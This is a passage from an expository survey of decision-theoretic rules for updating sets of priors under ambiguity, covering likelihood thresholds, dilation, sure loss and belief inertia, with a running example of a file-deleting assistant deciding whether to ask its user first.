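Kovach derives the rule from two axioms, in addition to maxmin preferences and consequentialism. The first, Weak Planning Consistency, requires that if a person finds "f on E, x elsewhere" at least as good as x before learning E, for an act f and a constant x, they find f at least as good as x afterwards. Pires's axiom also rules out an increase in f's value relative to x, which Kovach allows because the person may have discarded the prior that made f look bad. Weak Planning Consistency ensures that every distribution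 in the updated set comes from one of the original priors.

The second axiom, Monotone Reduction Consistency, involves drawing a state at random from a distribution p. Kate can swap any act for a lottery that pays what the act would pay in the state drawn. She accepts the swap for every act exactly when p is in her set, because the act's expected utility under p is then at least as high as its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose that after learning E she accepts every such swap when p is the updated version of one prior. The axiom then requires her to accept every swap when p is the updated version of any prior that gave E at least as high a probability. Kate must therefore keep the third expert if she keeps the second.

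Both axioms hold exactly when each event E has a threshold ρ(E). The threshold may differ between events, since Kate may trust some kinds of news more than others. A stronger version of the second axiom, which compares priors across events, makes the threshold the same for all events.

Kovach also proved that if two people have the same preferences before E, the one with the higher threshold is less ambiguity averse after it, meaning that whenever that person prefers a sure payoff to an act, the other does too. A higher threshold leaves a smaller set of priors, so no act's worst case gets worse. The converse holds only if thresholds that discard no priors are counted as 0, since they all lead to the same choices. Full Bayesian updating therefore gives the most ambiguity-averse choices after the evidence, and maximum-likelihood updating gives the least ambiguity-averse.

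### Shrinking the whole set

Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule moves every prior instead of testing each one. Let C*(E) be the set of priors that made E likeliest. The rule replaces C with

α C*(E) + (1 − α) C,

which contains every mixture of a prior from C*(E), with weight α, and a prior from C, with weight 1 − α. It then applies Bayes' rule to the result. Full Bayesian updating is the case α = 0 and maximum-likelihood updating the case α = 1.

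The assistant's set of priors is a triangle whose first corner is the only maximum-likelihood prior, so the triangle shrinks toward that corner and keeps its shape. The third corner moves along the edge to t = 1 − α, and the value of deleting reaches 5 when α is about 0.49.

| Setting of ρ or α | Deleting under threshold ρ | Deleting under shrinkage α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 0.25 | 2.73 | 3.97 |
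| 0.5 | 2.73 | 5.04 |
| 0.75 | 2.73 | 5.98 |
| 0.9 | 5.35 | 6.49 |
| 1 | 6.81 | 6.81 |

Cheng characterizes the rule by relaxing the axioms for the two extreme rules. Suppose the person is indifferent between f and x after learning E. Before learning E, they may rank "f on E, x elsewhere" below x but not above it, and they may rank "f on E, a sufficiently good payoff elsewhere" above "x on E, the same good payoff elsewhere" but not below it. These conditions put the updated set between those of the two extreme rules. Another axiom requires the person to be indifferent between two acts after learning E if they were indifferent beforehand under both kinds of payoff outside E, which forces α to be the same for every act.

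The proof chooses α so that two differences in value under the earlier preferences cancel. If the assistant gets 5 when the user leaves the folder alone, the plan to delete is worth 1.03 less than the plan to ask. If it gets 20, the plan to delete is worth 1.07 more. Weighted by 1 − α and α, these differences cancel at α = 1.03/2.10 ≈ 0.49, the same switching point as before.

No threshold reproduces this rule. In Kovach's urn, α = 1/2 moves the third corner halfway to the first, to (0.275, 0.375, 0.35), which gave "not yellow" a probability of 0.65. The shrunken set contains this prior but not the second corner, which gave "not yellow" a probability of 0.8. Any threshold low enough to keep the prior that gave 0.65 would also keep the one that gave 0.8. If the priors are forecasts by different experts, it is hard to justify dismissing an expert who predicted the news better than one whom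 Kate still consults.

Cheng's rule also has some of the instability of maximum likelihood. Suppose again that the designers put the probability of an unread deletion under h2 (only duplicates gone) at 0.79 or 0.81, on either side of the 0.8 for h1. The corner with the highest likelihood changes, and with α = 1/2 the value of deleting drops from 4.58 to 3.53. With a threshold of 0.9, the value is 3.57 in one case and 3.55 in the other.

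Small departures from the full Bayesian rule can matter a great deal in applications. Cheng examines a scheme by Beauchêne, Li and Li in which a sender uses ambiguous signals to influence a receiver. The sender does better than with any unambiguous signals if the receiver updates every prior, but worse if the receiver leans even slightly toward maximum likelihood. Cheng repairs the scheme by making every possible source of a signal equally likely to send it, so the receiver has no reason to discard any of them.

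### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

Neither Kovach nor Cheng says how large ρ or α should be. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill argues that the value should depend on the stakes. A person has a nested family of sets of priors, called a confidence ranking, and relies on larger sets for more important decisions. A larger set supports fewer judgements, but the person holds them with more confidence.

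After an event E, each set C in the family has its own cutoff, and the person keeps the priors p in C for which p(E) is at least that cutoff. Larger sets have lower cutoffs. If no prior in a small set passes, the person drops that set and uses the next larger one. Under the main axiom, if learning E overturns none of the person's conditional preferences at one level of stakes, it overturns none at any higher level.

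Hill illustrates the rule with an investor who knows nothing about a new drug and then learns that it cured 75 of 100 patients. Full Bayesian updating leaves the probability of a cure for the next patient anywhere from 0 to 1, and maximum likelihood sets it to 0.75. Suppose the set contains one prior for each possible cure rate. Keeping the rates that make this result at least a tenth as likely as 0.75 does gives a range of about 0.65 to 0.83, and lowering the cutoff to a hundredth widens it to about 0.61 to 0.86. The investor could use the narrower range for a small investment and the wider one for a large investment. By the same reasoning, the assistant should use a low cutoff when it might destroy an archive, which would lead it to ask first.

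Hill's cutoffs apply to the probability of the evidence under each prior. Kovach's test compares priors only with each other, so someone with a single prior keeps it however badly it predicted. Under Hill's rule, an investor with one precise model of the stock market can drop it after a crash that was nearly impossible under the model, and fall back on a wider set of models. But any long record of observations is improbable under every model, so a fixed cutoff would eventually reject them all. Hill's rule can avoid this because the cutoff can differ from one event to another, and Hill thinks a common likelihood ratio would be more reasonable than a common cutoff.

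### Starting from a best guess

Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, considers a person who has a set of plausible priors but acts on only one of them, a benchmark prior. After an event, the person keeps only the priors that made the event most likely. If several remain, the new benchmark is the one whose updated version is closest to the Bayesian update of the old benchmark, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

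Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and at least 10 green, and the benchmark prior for red, blue and green is (1/3, 4/9, 2/9). If the person learns that a drawn ball is not green, applying Bayes' rule to the benchmark would give blue a probability of 4/7. The person instead moves to the prior with the most blue balls, 50 of the 90, and gives blue 5/8. If the person learns that the ball is not red, they keep the benchmark, because this news has the same probability under every prior, and give blue 2/3, as Bayes' rule does.

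Suleymanov uses the model to explain why people who are indifferent to ambiguity may still depart from Bayes' rule, for instance by neglecting base rates or treating contrary evidence as support. The rule does not make the assistant more cautious. The benchmark is the best guess (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but only the first corner made the unread deletion most likely, so the assistant moves to that corner and deletes, which it values at 6.81.

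### When the order of evidence matters

A rule that discards priors can give different results depending on the order in which evidence arrives. Kovach's example has four states and the priors

(1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β, 1/4 − β), with β from 0 to 1/8.

Suppose a person who uses maximum likelihood first learns that the state is not the fourth. The prior with β = 1/8 gives this event the highest probability, so the person keeps only that prior. If the person then learns that the state is the first or the second, they give the first a probability of 2/3. Someone who learns straight away that the state is the first or the second keeps the prior with β = 0 and gives the first a probability of 1/2. Kovach calls this a primacy effect, since the early inference carries over into later beliefs.

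In this example, a threshold must exceed 6/7 to discard anything at the first step. A lower threshold discards something only if the priors in the set differ more. Take ρ = 0.1 and all mixtures of the priors (0.03, 0.01, 0, 0.96) and (0.01, 0.03, 0.96, 0). Both priors give "the first or the second" a probability of 0.04, so someone who learns this at once drops nothing, and the first state's probability ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. But "not the fourth" has probability 0.04 under the first prior and 1 under the second. Someone who learns "not the fourth" and then "the first or the second" drops the mixtures close to the first prior, which lowers the top of the range to 0.72. The same effect occurs for any threshold above 0 if the first two states are rare enough under both priors.

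Full Bayesian updating gives the same result in stages as all at once, because it drops no priors and Bayes' rule does not depend on order. If B is part of A, updating a prior on A and then on B gives a state s in B the probability [p(s)/p(A)] / [p(B)/p(A)] = p(s)/p(B), which is the result of updating on B alone. Cheng's rule does not guarantee this. In Kovach's example, any α above 0 removes the prior with β = 0 at the first step, although the second piece of evidence favours it.

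The assistant's beliefs also depend on the order of the observations. Suppose it uses ρ = 0.9, and the user deletes one folder unread and leaves another alone. Deleting everything is then worth −2.35 if the assistant sees the deletion first and −3.37 if it sees the deletion second. If it instead tests the original priors against both observations together, the value is −4.43.

Epstein and Schneider take the last approach. After each observation, they retest every original prior against all the data so far, so a prior rejected earlier can be readmitted. The assistant would have to store its original priors and the likelihood of everything it has seen.

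*The Price of Relearning* (2026) shows that starting afresh also has a drawback, because it can reverse a plan. Suppose a person puts the probability of a state H between 0.3 and 0.7, then sees a signal that is four times as likely under H as otherwise. Full Bayesian updating gives a range of 0.63 to 0.90, and a bet that pays 1 if H is true and −1 if not is worth 0.26 at the lower end. The person therefore plans to take a sure payoff of 0.3 instead. If they construct a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 after the signal, the bet is worth 0.4 and they take it. Dropping priors with a threshold of 0.68 would also raise the lower end to 0.7 and reverse the plan.

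### Learning in the long run

A threshold above 0 lets someone who starts from complete ignorance learn, which full Bayesian updating does not. Suppose the assistant's set contains every distribution over the three hypotheses, and the user deletes n folders unread, independently given what the user wants. The prior that is certain of h1 (all old files gone) gives this record the highest probability, 0.8ⁿ. Any prior that passes the test gives it at least ρ × 0.8ⁿ, and at most 0.4ⁿ of that can come from h2 and h3. After Bayes' rule, h2 and h3 together have a probability of at most

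(1/2)ⁿ / ρ.

Each deletion halves the bound, and the threshold only changes its starting value. With ρ = 0.5, deleting everything is worth 7.33 after two unread deletions, so the assistant goes ahead. With ρ = 0.1, it goes ahead only after four. Two folders are little evidence for an assistant that began with no opinion, so the choice of threshold matters greatly when there have been few deletions.

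Epstein and Schneider proved a more general result, for a person who is also unsure how the evidence arises. In one of their examples, an urn holds five balls. A coin toss permanently fixed the colour of one of them, the coin ball. In every period, a new administrator replaces the other four with at least one black ball and at least one white ball among them. The person sees one draw per period and tries to learn the colour of the coin ball. The person considers many hypotheses about the other balls and tests each one together with a prior.

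If more than half of the draws are black in the long run, the person becomes certain that the coin ball is black, for every ρ above 0. With ρ = 0 and 60 per cent black draws, the updated set still includes a probability near 1 that the coin ball is white, since a white coin ball and three black balls in every urn would also give 60 per cent black draws. If 30 of 50 draws are black, that sequence is about 20 million times less probable under this explanation than under the best one, so any ordinary threshold rejects it.

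The theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses, observed frequencies that converge, and a single hypothesis that fits them best. At least one prior must give that hypothesis a positive probability, and every prior that does so must give it at least some fixed positive amount. All the surviving priors then converge on the best-fitting hypothesis, which may be false if the list omits the true one.

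Ambiguity about the next draw remains even when the person is sure that the coin ball is black, because the next urn may hold one to three other black balls. The probability of a black draw therefore lies between 2/5 and 4/5. More evidence can also temporarily increase ambiguity. With ρ = 0.001 and 60 per cent black draws, the range of probabilities for the coin ball widens between the fifth and twentieth draws, then narrows.

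Whether ambiguity disappears with learning depends on the form of the test used to drop priors. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* replaces the likelihood ratio with a test based on expected log-likelihoods, and finds that ambiguity can persist even when the urn never changes.

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) suggests that caution can slow learning considerably when the quality of evidence is unknown. It studies a person who chooses an updating rule in advance, rather than using a threshold, to minimize the largest expected loss relative to someone who knows how reliable the evidence is. If the source is fixed and even slightly informative, the person eventually learns the truth. After n observations, the error shrinks in proportion to e raised to the power −C√n, for some constant C, whereas for someone who knows the source's reliability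 the exponent is proportional to n. In large samples, the person always infers too little because they guard against the possibility that the evidence is nearly worthless.

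## When evidence widens beliefs, leaves them unmoved or guarantees a loss

A person with a set of priors can sometimes predict that evidence will make their beliefs vaguer, whatever it turns out to be. Under some updating rules they can also predict that their beliefs will sharpen, or that a probability will rise. None of this can happen to someone with a single prior. Their probability for an event is the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is, so if one observation would raise it, another must lower it.

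Let low(A) and up(A) be the lower and upper probabilities of an event A, and suppose the person will make exactly one of the observations E₁ to Eₙ. Gong and Meng define the following terms, each relative to an updating rule:

- Dilation: the interval for A widens after every observation, so low(A | Eᵢ) < low(A) and up(A | Eᵢ) > up(A) for every i.
- Contraction: the interval narrows after every observation, so low(A | Eᵢ) > low(A) and up(A | Eᵢ) < up(A) for every i.
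- Sure loss: the whole interval moves in the same direction after every observation, so low(A | Eᵢ) > up(A) for every i, or up(A | Eᵢ) < low(A) for every i.

Weaker forms of dilation and contraction allow one end of the interval to stay the same. Ellsberg's urn is not a case of dilation under full Bayesian updating, because learning "not yellow" widens the interval for the probability of red, but learning "yellow" would reduce that probability to 0.

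### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

In an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman, a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler. Nobody knows anything about who will win, so the boxer's probability of winning can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A person who saw both the fight and the toss says that the results match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

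After this report, "heads" and "the boxer won" are the same event, so they should have the same probability interval. Before the report, heads had probability exactly 1/2 and "the boxer won" had the interval [0, 1], so at least one of these has to change. The same is true if the witness reports a mismatch, because "heads" is then the same event as "the wrestler won".

Under full Bayesian updating, the report dilates the person's belief about a coin they know to be fair. Let a be the probability that the boxer wins if the coin lands heads, and b the probability that he wins if it lands tails. A match (heads and a win, or tails and a loss) has probability a/2 + (1 − b)/2, so after a report of a match, Bayes' rule gives heads the probability a/(a + 1 − b). As a and b vary, this takes every value from 0 to 1. A report of a mismatch has the same effect.

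Maximum-likelihood updating changes beliefs about the fight. It keeps only the prior with a = 1 and b = 0, which makes a match certain, and gives both heads and the boxer probability 1/2. Dempster's rule gives the same answer by moving the mass of 1/2 on "heads, either winner" to "heads, boxer", and the other 1/2 to "tails, wrestler". The boxer's probability is also 1/2 after a mismatch, so either report contracts beliefs about the fight from complete ignorance to a single probability, although the witness revealed nothing about either fighter's strength. The geometric rule gives no answer, because no mass lies entirely inside "match".

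The probability of heads still dilates to [0, 1] even if we assume the fight and the coin are independent. Then a = b = q, so a match has probability 1/2 under every prior, and heads has probability q after the report. Maximum-likelihood updating now produces the same dilation, because all the priors give the report the same probability and the rule discards none of them.

### Three prisoners and two losing bets

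Three prisoners, A, B and C, are awaiting execution, and a random draw has pardoned one of them. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully says "B". If the draw pardoned C, the guard had to say "B". If it pardoned A, he could have named either, and he said "B" with some unknown probability δ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A will live is

(δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ/(1 + δ).

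Full Bayesian updating considers every δ from 0 to 1 and gives A the interval [0, 1/2]. The interval would be the same if the guard had said "C", so A's probability dilates from exactly 1/3 whichever answer he gives. Maximum-likelihood updating sets δ to 1, which makes the answer "B" most probable, and gives A probability 1/2. Dempster's rule gives the same result, and the geometric rule, which in effect sets δ to 0, gives A probability 0. These three rules also give the same answers after "C" as after "B". The first two do so by treating the guard as favouring whichever name he gave, and the geometric rule by treating him as favouring the other name.

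Suppose that someone with the same information as A buys any ticket that costs less than its expected value. A seller who knows which rule the buyer uses can profit whatever the guard says:

- Dempster's rule or maximum likelihood: before the guard speaks, the buyer pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A dies, which is worth 2/3 to them. Afterwards, they pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if A lives, which is now worth 1/2. They have paid 1.05, and exactly one ticket wins, so they lose 0.05.
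- The geometric rule: the buyer first pays 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if A lives, which is worth 1/3. After the guard speaks, they are certain that A will die and pay 0.95 for a ticket that pays 1 if A dies. They have paid 1.25 and receive 1, so they lose 0.25.

The milder rules can produce the same loss. With a likelihood threshold ρ, a prior is kept if (1 + δ)/2 is at least ρ. At ρ = 0.9, only priors with δ of at least 0.8 are kept, and A's probability of living is at least 0.44 after either answer. The loss disappears when ρ is 3/4 or lower. Under Cheng's shrinkage rule, it disappears when α is 1/2 or lower.

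After the guard has spoken, someone who updates every prior would pay nothing for the ticket on A's survival and at most 1/2 for the ticket on A's death. Together with the opposite ticket, bought earlier, the total is at most 5/6, so these purchases cannot guarantee a loss. This depends on the convention in Walley's theory that a person buys at the lower expectation, sells at the upper one, and may refuse to trade in between. A person who ranks acts by maxmin expected utility must choose between keeping a ticket and selling it. If they paid 0.60 for the ticket on A's death, which is worth only 1/2 to them after either answer, they would then sell it for 0.55 and lose 0.05 for certain.

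### What each rule can and cannot do

Gong and Meng proved that full Bayesian updating can neither contract an interval nor incur a sure loss in the sense defined above. Take the prior p that gives A its lowest probability. Under p,

low(A) = p(A | E₁) p(E₁) + … + p(A | Eₙ) p(Eₙ),

and each p(A | Eᵢ) is at least low(A | Eᵢ). If every updated lower probability were above low(A), the average on the right would be too, which is impossible. So at least one observation must leave the lower probability no higher than before. The same argument shows that at least one observation must leave the upper probability no lower. The proof works for any closed set of priors that give the observations positive probability, whether or not the set is the core of a capacity.

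For convex capacities, full Bayesian updating also gives the widest intervals, so it dilates an event whenever Dempster's rule or the geometric rule does. If one of those two rules raises an event's interval after every observation and the other lowers it, as happens with prisoner A, full Bayesian updating must dilate the event.

Another of their theorems concerns evidence with two possible outcomes. If the evidence dilates an event under the geometric rule, it contracts the event under Dempster's rule, and vice versa. They illustrate this with a hypothetical poll that asks voters which of two candidates they support and which of two parties they identify with. In the first version below, 40 per cent of voters answer both questions, 20 per cent give only a candidate, 20 per cent give only a party and 20 per cent answer neither. In the second, the figures are 48, 24, 24 and 4 per cent. Answers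 are evenly split in both versions. The table gives the range of support for one candidate before and after learning a voter's party. The range after learning the party is the same for either party.

| Voters who answer neither question | Before | Full Bayesian | Dempster | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30–0.70 | 0.17–0.83 | 0.29–0.71 | 0.33–0.67 |
| 4% | 0.36–0.64 | 0.23–0.77 | 0.375–0.625 | 0.33–0.67 |

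When more answers are missing, learning a person's party dilates beliefs about their vote under Dempster's rule and contracts them under the geometric rule. When fewer are missing, the two rules switch places. Whether party membership is informative under either rule therefore depends on how many people skipped the questions, and the two rules lead to opposite conclusions.

The remaining theorem is that full Bayesian updating cannot remove complete ignorance about A. The set contains priors that give A probability 0 and others that give it probability 1. Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged as long as the priors give the evidence positive probability, so the interval stays at [0, 1]. The geometric rule has the same defect. Its lower probability is never below the full Bayesian one, but it equals low(A and E)/low(E), whose numerator is 0. Dempster's rule can learn from ignorance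 but can incur a sure loss. Gong and Meng point out that avoiding sure loss and learning from ignorance both seem to be basic requirements, and that none of the three rules meets both.

### Belief inertia

When evidence leaves beliefs unmoved, philosophers call it belief inertia. Their standard example is a coin of unknown bias, which Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* takes from the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce holds that a person's set of priors should contain every prior compatible with their evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the coin must then include every distribution over its possible biases, so the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 0 to 1.

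A prior that is certain of tails drops out when the coin first lands heads. But the set also contains priors that allow every possible bias and change slowly. One of them is equivalent to having already seen 10,000 tosses, almost all tails. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, it still gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.0075. However long the record, the set contains another prior that changes even less, so the interval never narrows.

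Knowing that the coin's possible biases are symmetric helps only a little. Suppose the coin comes from an urn in which every coin with one bias is matched by another with the opposite bias. Every prior is then symmetric, and heads has probability 1/2 on the first toss. If that toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next ranges from 1/2 to 1. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the range is still from 1/2 to almost 1, so the person has learned practically nothing from the other 99 tosses.

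Joyce accepts inertia in such cases, but Vallinder argues that it cannot be confined to them. Before a person has any evidence, almost no prior is ruled out, so on Joyce's view the starting set must be enormous, and nearly all later beliefs will be inert. One way to avoid this is to start with a smaller set. Suppose each prior is equivalent to having seen two earlier tosses, split in any way between heads and tails, including fractions. The probability of heads on the first toss can still be anything between 0 and 1, but after 75 heads in 100 tosses it lies between 75/102 and 77/102, or 0.735 and 0.755. The priors that made heads on the next toss very improbable had also made the observed heads very improbable, so the evidence changes them a lot. Walley proposed a model of this kind.

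The evidence gives no reason to count the priors as two tosses. If they counted as 20, the range after the same record would be 0.625 to 0.792. Vallinder concludes that avoiding inertia requires letting the person choose the starting set, which loses much of the advantage Joyce claimed over Bayesians who choose one prior. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents the problem as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, since they must either stay ambivalent or make a choice that the evidence does not support.

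Other philosophers are more optimistic. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve the problem by constraining the set as a whole. Such a constraint can favour sets that respond to evidence without treating any single prior as unreasonable. This suits the coin example, where no single unresponsive prior is obviously at fault. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of sets, and that sets of priors are better than single priors at combining avoidance of sure loss, the ability to learn, and independence from how the problem is described. These proposals concern which set to start with, whereas the likelihood thresholds of Kovach, Hill, and Epstein and Schneider keep the large set and change the updating rule, which can lead to sure loss.

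Data can even increase ambiguity, as Zimper (2011), in *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?*, showed for beliefs that mix one trusted probability model with a weight δ of complete ignorance. In the purely pessimistic case, full Bayesian updating on a record to which the trusted model gave probability r changes the weight of ignorance to

δ / [δ + (1 − δ)r].

Any specific long record is improbable. If δ is 0.1 and r is 1/1000, roughly the probability of a particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses, the weight of ignorance rises to 0.99. Dempster's rule gives the same result. The file-deleting assistant avoids this because it treats its model of the human as known. An assistant that was also ignorant about how its observations arise would become less certain as it observed more.

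### Whether dilation is a fault

Dilation seems less strange given what the person knows about how the evidence is related to the event. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that full Bayesian updating dilates an event only if the set contains a prior under which the event and the evidence are independent. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, adds that a dilating set also includes priors under which the evidence supports the event and others under which it counts against the event. In the prisoners' case, "B" is good news for A if δ is above 1/2, bad news if it is below, and no news if it is exactly 1/2. A's interval is wide because A does not know which of these is true.

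Dilation does not occur in the assistant's case because the direction of the evidence is known. An unread deletion lowered the range for h3 (archive kept), and leaving the folder alone would have raised it from 0.16–0.36 to 0.30–0.59. Dilation could occur if the designers did not know whether users delete folders unread because they want them gone or because they are confused.

*Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) shows that dilation need not increase a person's uncertainty overall. Suppose two priors give an event G probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and agree that an independent coin is fair. Both give probability 1/2 to a match, in which G and heads both occur or both fail to occur. If the coin lands heads, a match occurs exactly when G does, so its probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. This extends the priors' existing disagreement about G to the match, but their largest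 disagreement over any event stays at 0.8.

Some philosophers, including Roger White, nevertheless take dilation as a reason to reject sets of priors. Dilation also has awkward practical effects, such as making an agent willing to pay to avoid information. Wheeler responds by keeping full Bayesian updating and choosing a different decision rule, since under some decision rules free information is never harmful in expectation. He concedes that no decision rule is best in every case. But he thinks sure loss disqualifies Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, except in special cases where they avoid it.

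Gong and Meng weigh dilation and sure loss more evenly. If an interval estimates some true probability, they find dilation troubling, because information ought to improve estimates, but think sure loss may be acceptable. If the ends of the interval are betting prices, they consider a sure loss unacceptable, while dilation only makes the person decline more bets. They also criticize the full Bayesian rule for a kind of overfitting. If A's probability is x after "B", it must be (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x) after "C", so it can be 1/2 after one answer only if it is 0 after the other. The rule assumes a different guard for each extreme, and a person who reads the two intervals separately will miss the connection.

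A choice can still be clear after dilation. If A could exchange fates with C after hearing "B", A should do so under full Bayesian updating, because A's probability of living is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant should switch doors after the host opens one with no prize behind it.

One defence of Dempster's rule questions whether betting is the right test. Shafer measures degrees of belief by comparison with coded messages, not by betting prices, so a combination of losing bets does not directly refute them. His demand for a protocol also matters. Gong and Meng point out that the witness to the fight might mean that he merely saw both results, or that he knows the coin decides the fight. On the second reading, 1/2 is the right probability for the boxer. Similarly, prisoner A would be right to move to 1/2 on learning that the guard always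 names B when he truthfully can.

On these readings, however, the evidence is a fact about how the results come about, and "match" and "mismatch" are no longer two outcomes of one process. A seller could not plan for both, so the argument from sure loss fails. But in the original story the guard reveals only a name, which gives A no reason to adopt the second reading. Refusing to treat beliefs as prices does not help much either if one must act on them. When the assistant chooses between deleting and asking, it takes a gamble whose terms depend on its probabilities.

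### Rules built to avoid dilation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, start from the principle that not all news can be bad news. If an act would be worth at most c after every possible observation, it must be worth at most c now. Full Bayesian updating violates this principle because a ticket on prisoner A's survival is worth 1/3 before the guard speaks and 0 after either answer. Dempster's rule violates it for the ticket on A's death, which falls from 2/3 to 1/2 after either answer.

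Their proxy rule works on belief functions. When a set with positive mass spans several possible observations, the rule divides the mass among them in proportion to the number of the set's states in each, and then conditions. In the prisoners' case, the mass of 1/3 on "A lives" covers the answers "B" and "C", so each gets 1/6. After "B", A's probability of living is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, unchanged. Updating only the priors that give each observation the probability it receives from this division has the same result, and in this case the only such prior is the one with δ = 1/2. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow each get 1/3, so after "not yellow" both red and black have probability 1/2.

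Gul and Pesendorfer proved that this is the only rule that satisfies their principle along with three further conditions, one of which requires the rule to treat all states alike. That condition makes the answer depend on how one describes the states. Suppose an unknown proportion of the black balls carry a dot. The mass of 2/3 is now split equally among dotted black, plain black and yellow, so black gets 4/9. After "not yellow", black has probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, although the dots give no information about how many black balls there are.

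In return, the proxy rule lets a person learn from an unreliable source. In one of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples, the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, each with a known prior probability. With a small probability ε, the record of tosses comes from a source about which the person knows nothing. Under full Bayesian updating, the interval of probabilities for each chance eventually widens to [0, 1], because some prior attributes the exact record to the unknown source under one chance but not the other. Under Dempster's rule, the probabilities return to their starting values, because the unknown source explains the record equally well in both cases. The proxy rule spreads ε evenly over all possible records. If heads make up less than 42 per cent of a long record, the person becomes certain that the chance is 1/3. If they make up more than 58 per cent, the person becomes certain that it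 is 2/3. Between those figures, random noise fits the record better than either chance, so the person learns nothing.

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, considers a person who has an exact prior over the states but is unsure how likely the evidence is in each. The rule gives each state the highest likelihood that any prior allows, and then applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of s is proportional to (prior probability of s) × (highest likelihood of the evidence in s).

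The result is always a single distribution, so an exact belief cannot dilate. The order of independent signals makes no difference. In the boxer example, a match could have been certain whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. But the highest likelihoods may come from different priors, so the result need not be the Bayesian update of any of them. In the prisoners example, the answer "B" was certain if C was pardoned and could have been certain if A was, so A's probability rises to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 after the answer "C", which leaves the person open to the same losing bets as a user of Dempster's rule.

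Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, aim for reliable predictions instead of updating earlier beliefs. They require that, for every α, the probability that an event is true but was given an upper probability of at most α is at most α. Dempster's rule fails this test because it gives A a 1/2 probability of dying after either answer, while A dies with probability 2/3. Full Bayesian updating passes, but Liu and Martin think its interval for A's survival, from 0 to 1/2, is wider than necessary. Their own method narrows it to between 0 and 1/3.

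| Rule | Heads, given a match | Boxer won, given a match | Prisoner A lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1/2 | [0, 1] | 1/3 |
| Full Bayesian | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1/2] |
| Maximum likelihood, Dempster | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Proxy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Highest likelihood in each state | 1/2 | needs an exact prior | 1/2 |
| Liu and Martin's method | 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1/3] |

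In the boxer example, Liu and Martin's method analyses the coin and the fight separately. It leaves the coin at 1/2 and the fight at [0, 1], so neither dilates nor contracts. After a match, a ticket on heads and a ticket on the boxer pay in the same circumstances, but a person who used these intervals as prices would pay almost 1/2 for the first and nothing for the second.

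## When choices after the evidence break plans made before it

A person who expects evidence can plan what to do after each thing they might learn. Their choices are dynamically consistent if the plan that was best before the evidence is still best after it. They are consequentialist if choices after the evidence ignore what the person would have received if the evidence had been different. Someone with one prior who updates by Bayes' rule has both properties. Under the maxmin criterion, the two properties can conflict, as they do in Ellsberg's urn.

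Suppose a person will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they will bet on red or on black. If it is, they receive a fixed payoff that they know from the start.

| Payoff on yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Full Bayesian choice after "not yellow" | Maximum-likelihood choice after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | red, against the plan | black |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | red | black, against the plan |

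The two rules differ because their axioms assume different payoffs for yellow. The plan switches from red to black when yellow pays 1/2. Pires's axiom for the full Bayesian rule assumes each bet's own updated value, which is below 1/2, so that rule agrees with the plan when yellow pays less than 1/2. The axiom for maximum likelihood assumes the best payoff, 1, so that rule agrees with the plan when yellow pays more than 1/2.

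In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use an urn of this kind to show that another rule of the same type would not help. After the evidence "not yellow", the two rows offer the same choice with the same information. A consequentialist must therefore choose the same way in both, so a strict preference for either colour breaks one of the plans.

The conflict comes from taking the minimum over the priors, not from having several. In a model by Truman Bewley, a person gives up their current plan only for an alternative that is better under every prior. Zierhut (2019) finds in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* that full Bayesian updating guarantees dynamic consistency for such people. Each prior ranks two acts the same way before and after Bayes' rule, so unanimity among the priors also survives. In the urn, neither colour is better under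 every λ after the announcement, so the person keeps the plan.

### Paying to stay ignorant

People who don't foresee that they will change their minds can make choices that leave them worse off whatever happens. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give an example that works like this in Ellsberg's urn. A person who updates every prior is offered a free ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow. For a small fee, they can instead wait to hear whether the ball is yellow and then choose between red and black, with yellow paying 1 either way. They pay the fee because they plan to choose black, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. But after hearing "not yellow" they choose red, so they have paid for a ticket they could have had for free, and they are worse off by the fee whatever the colour of the ball.

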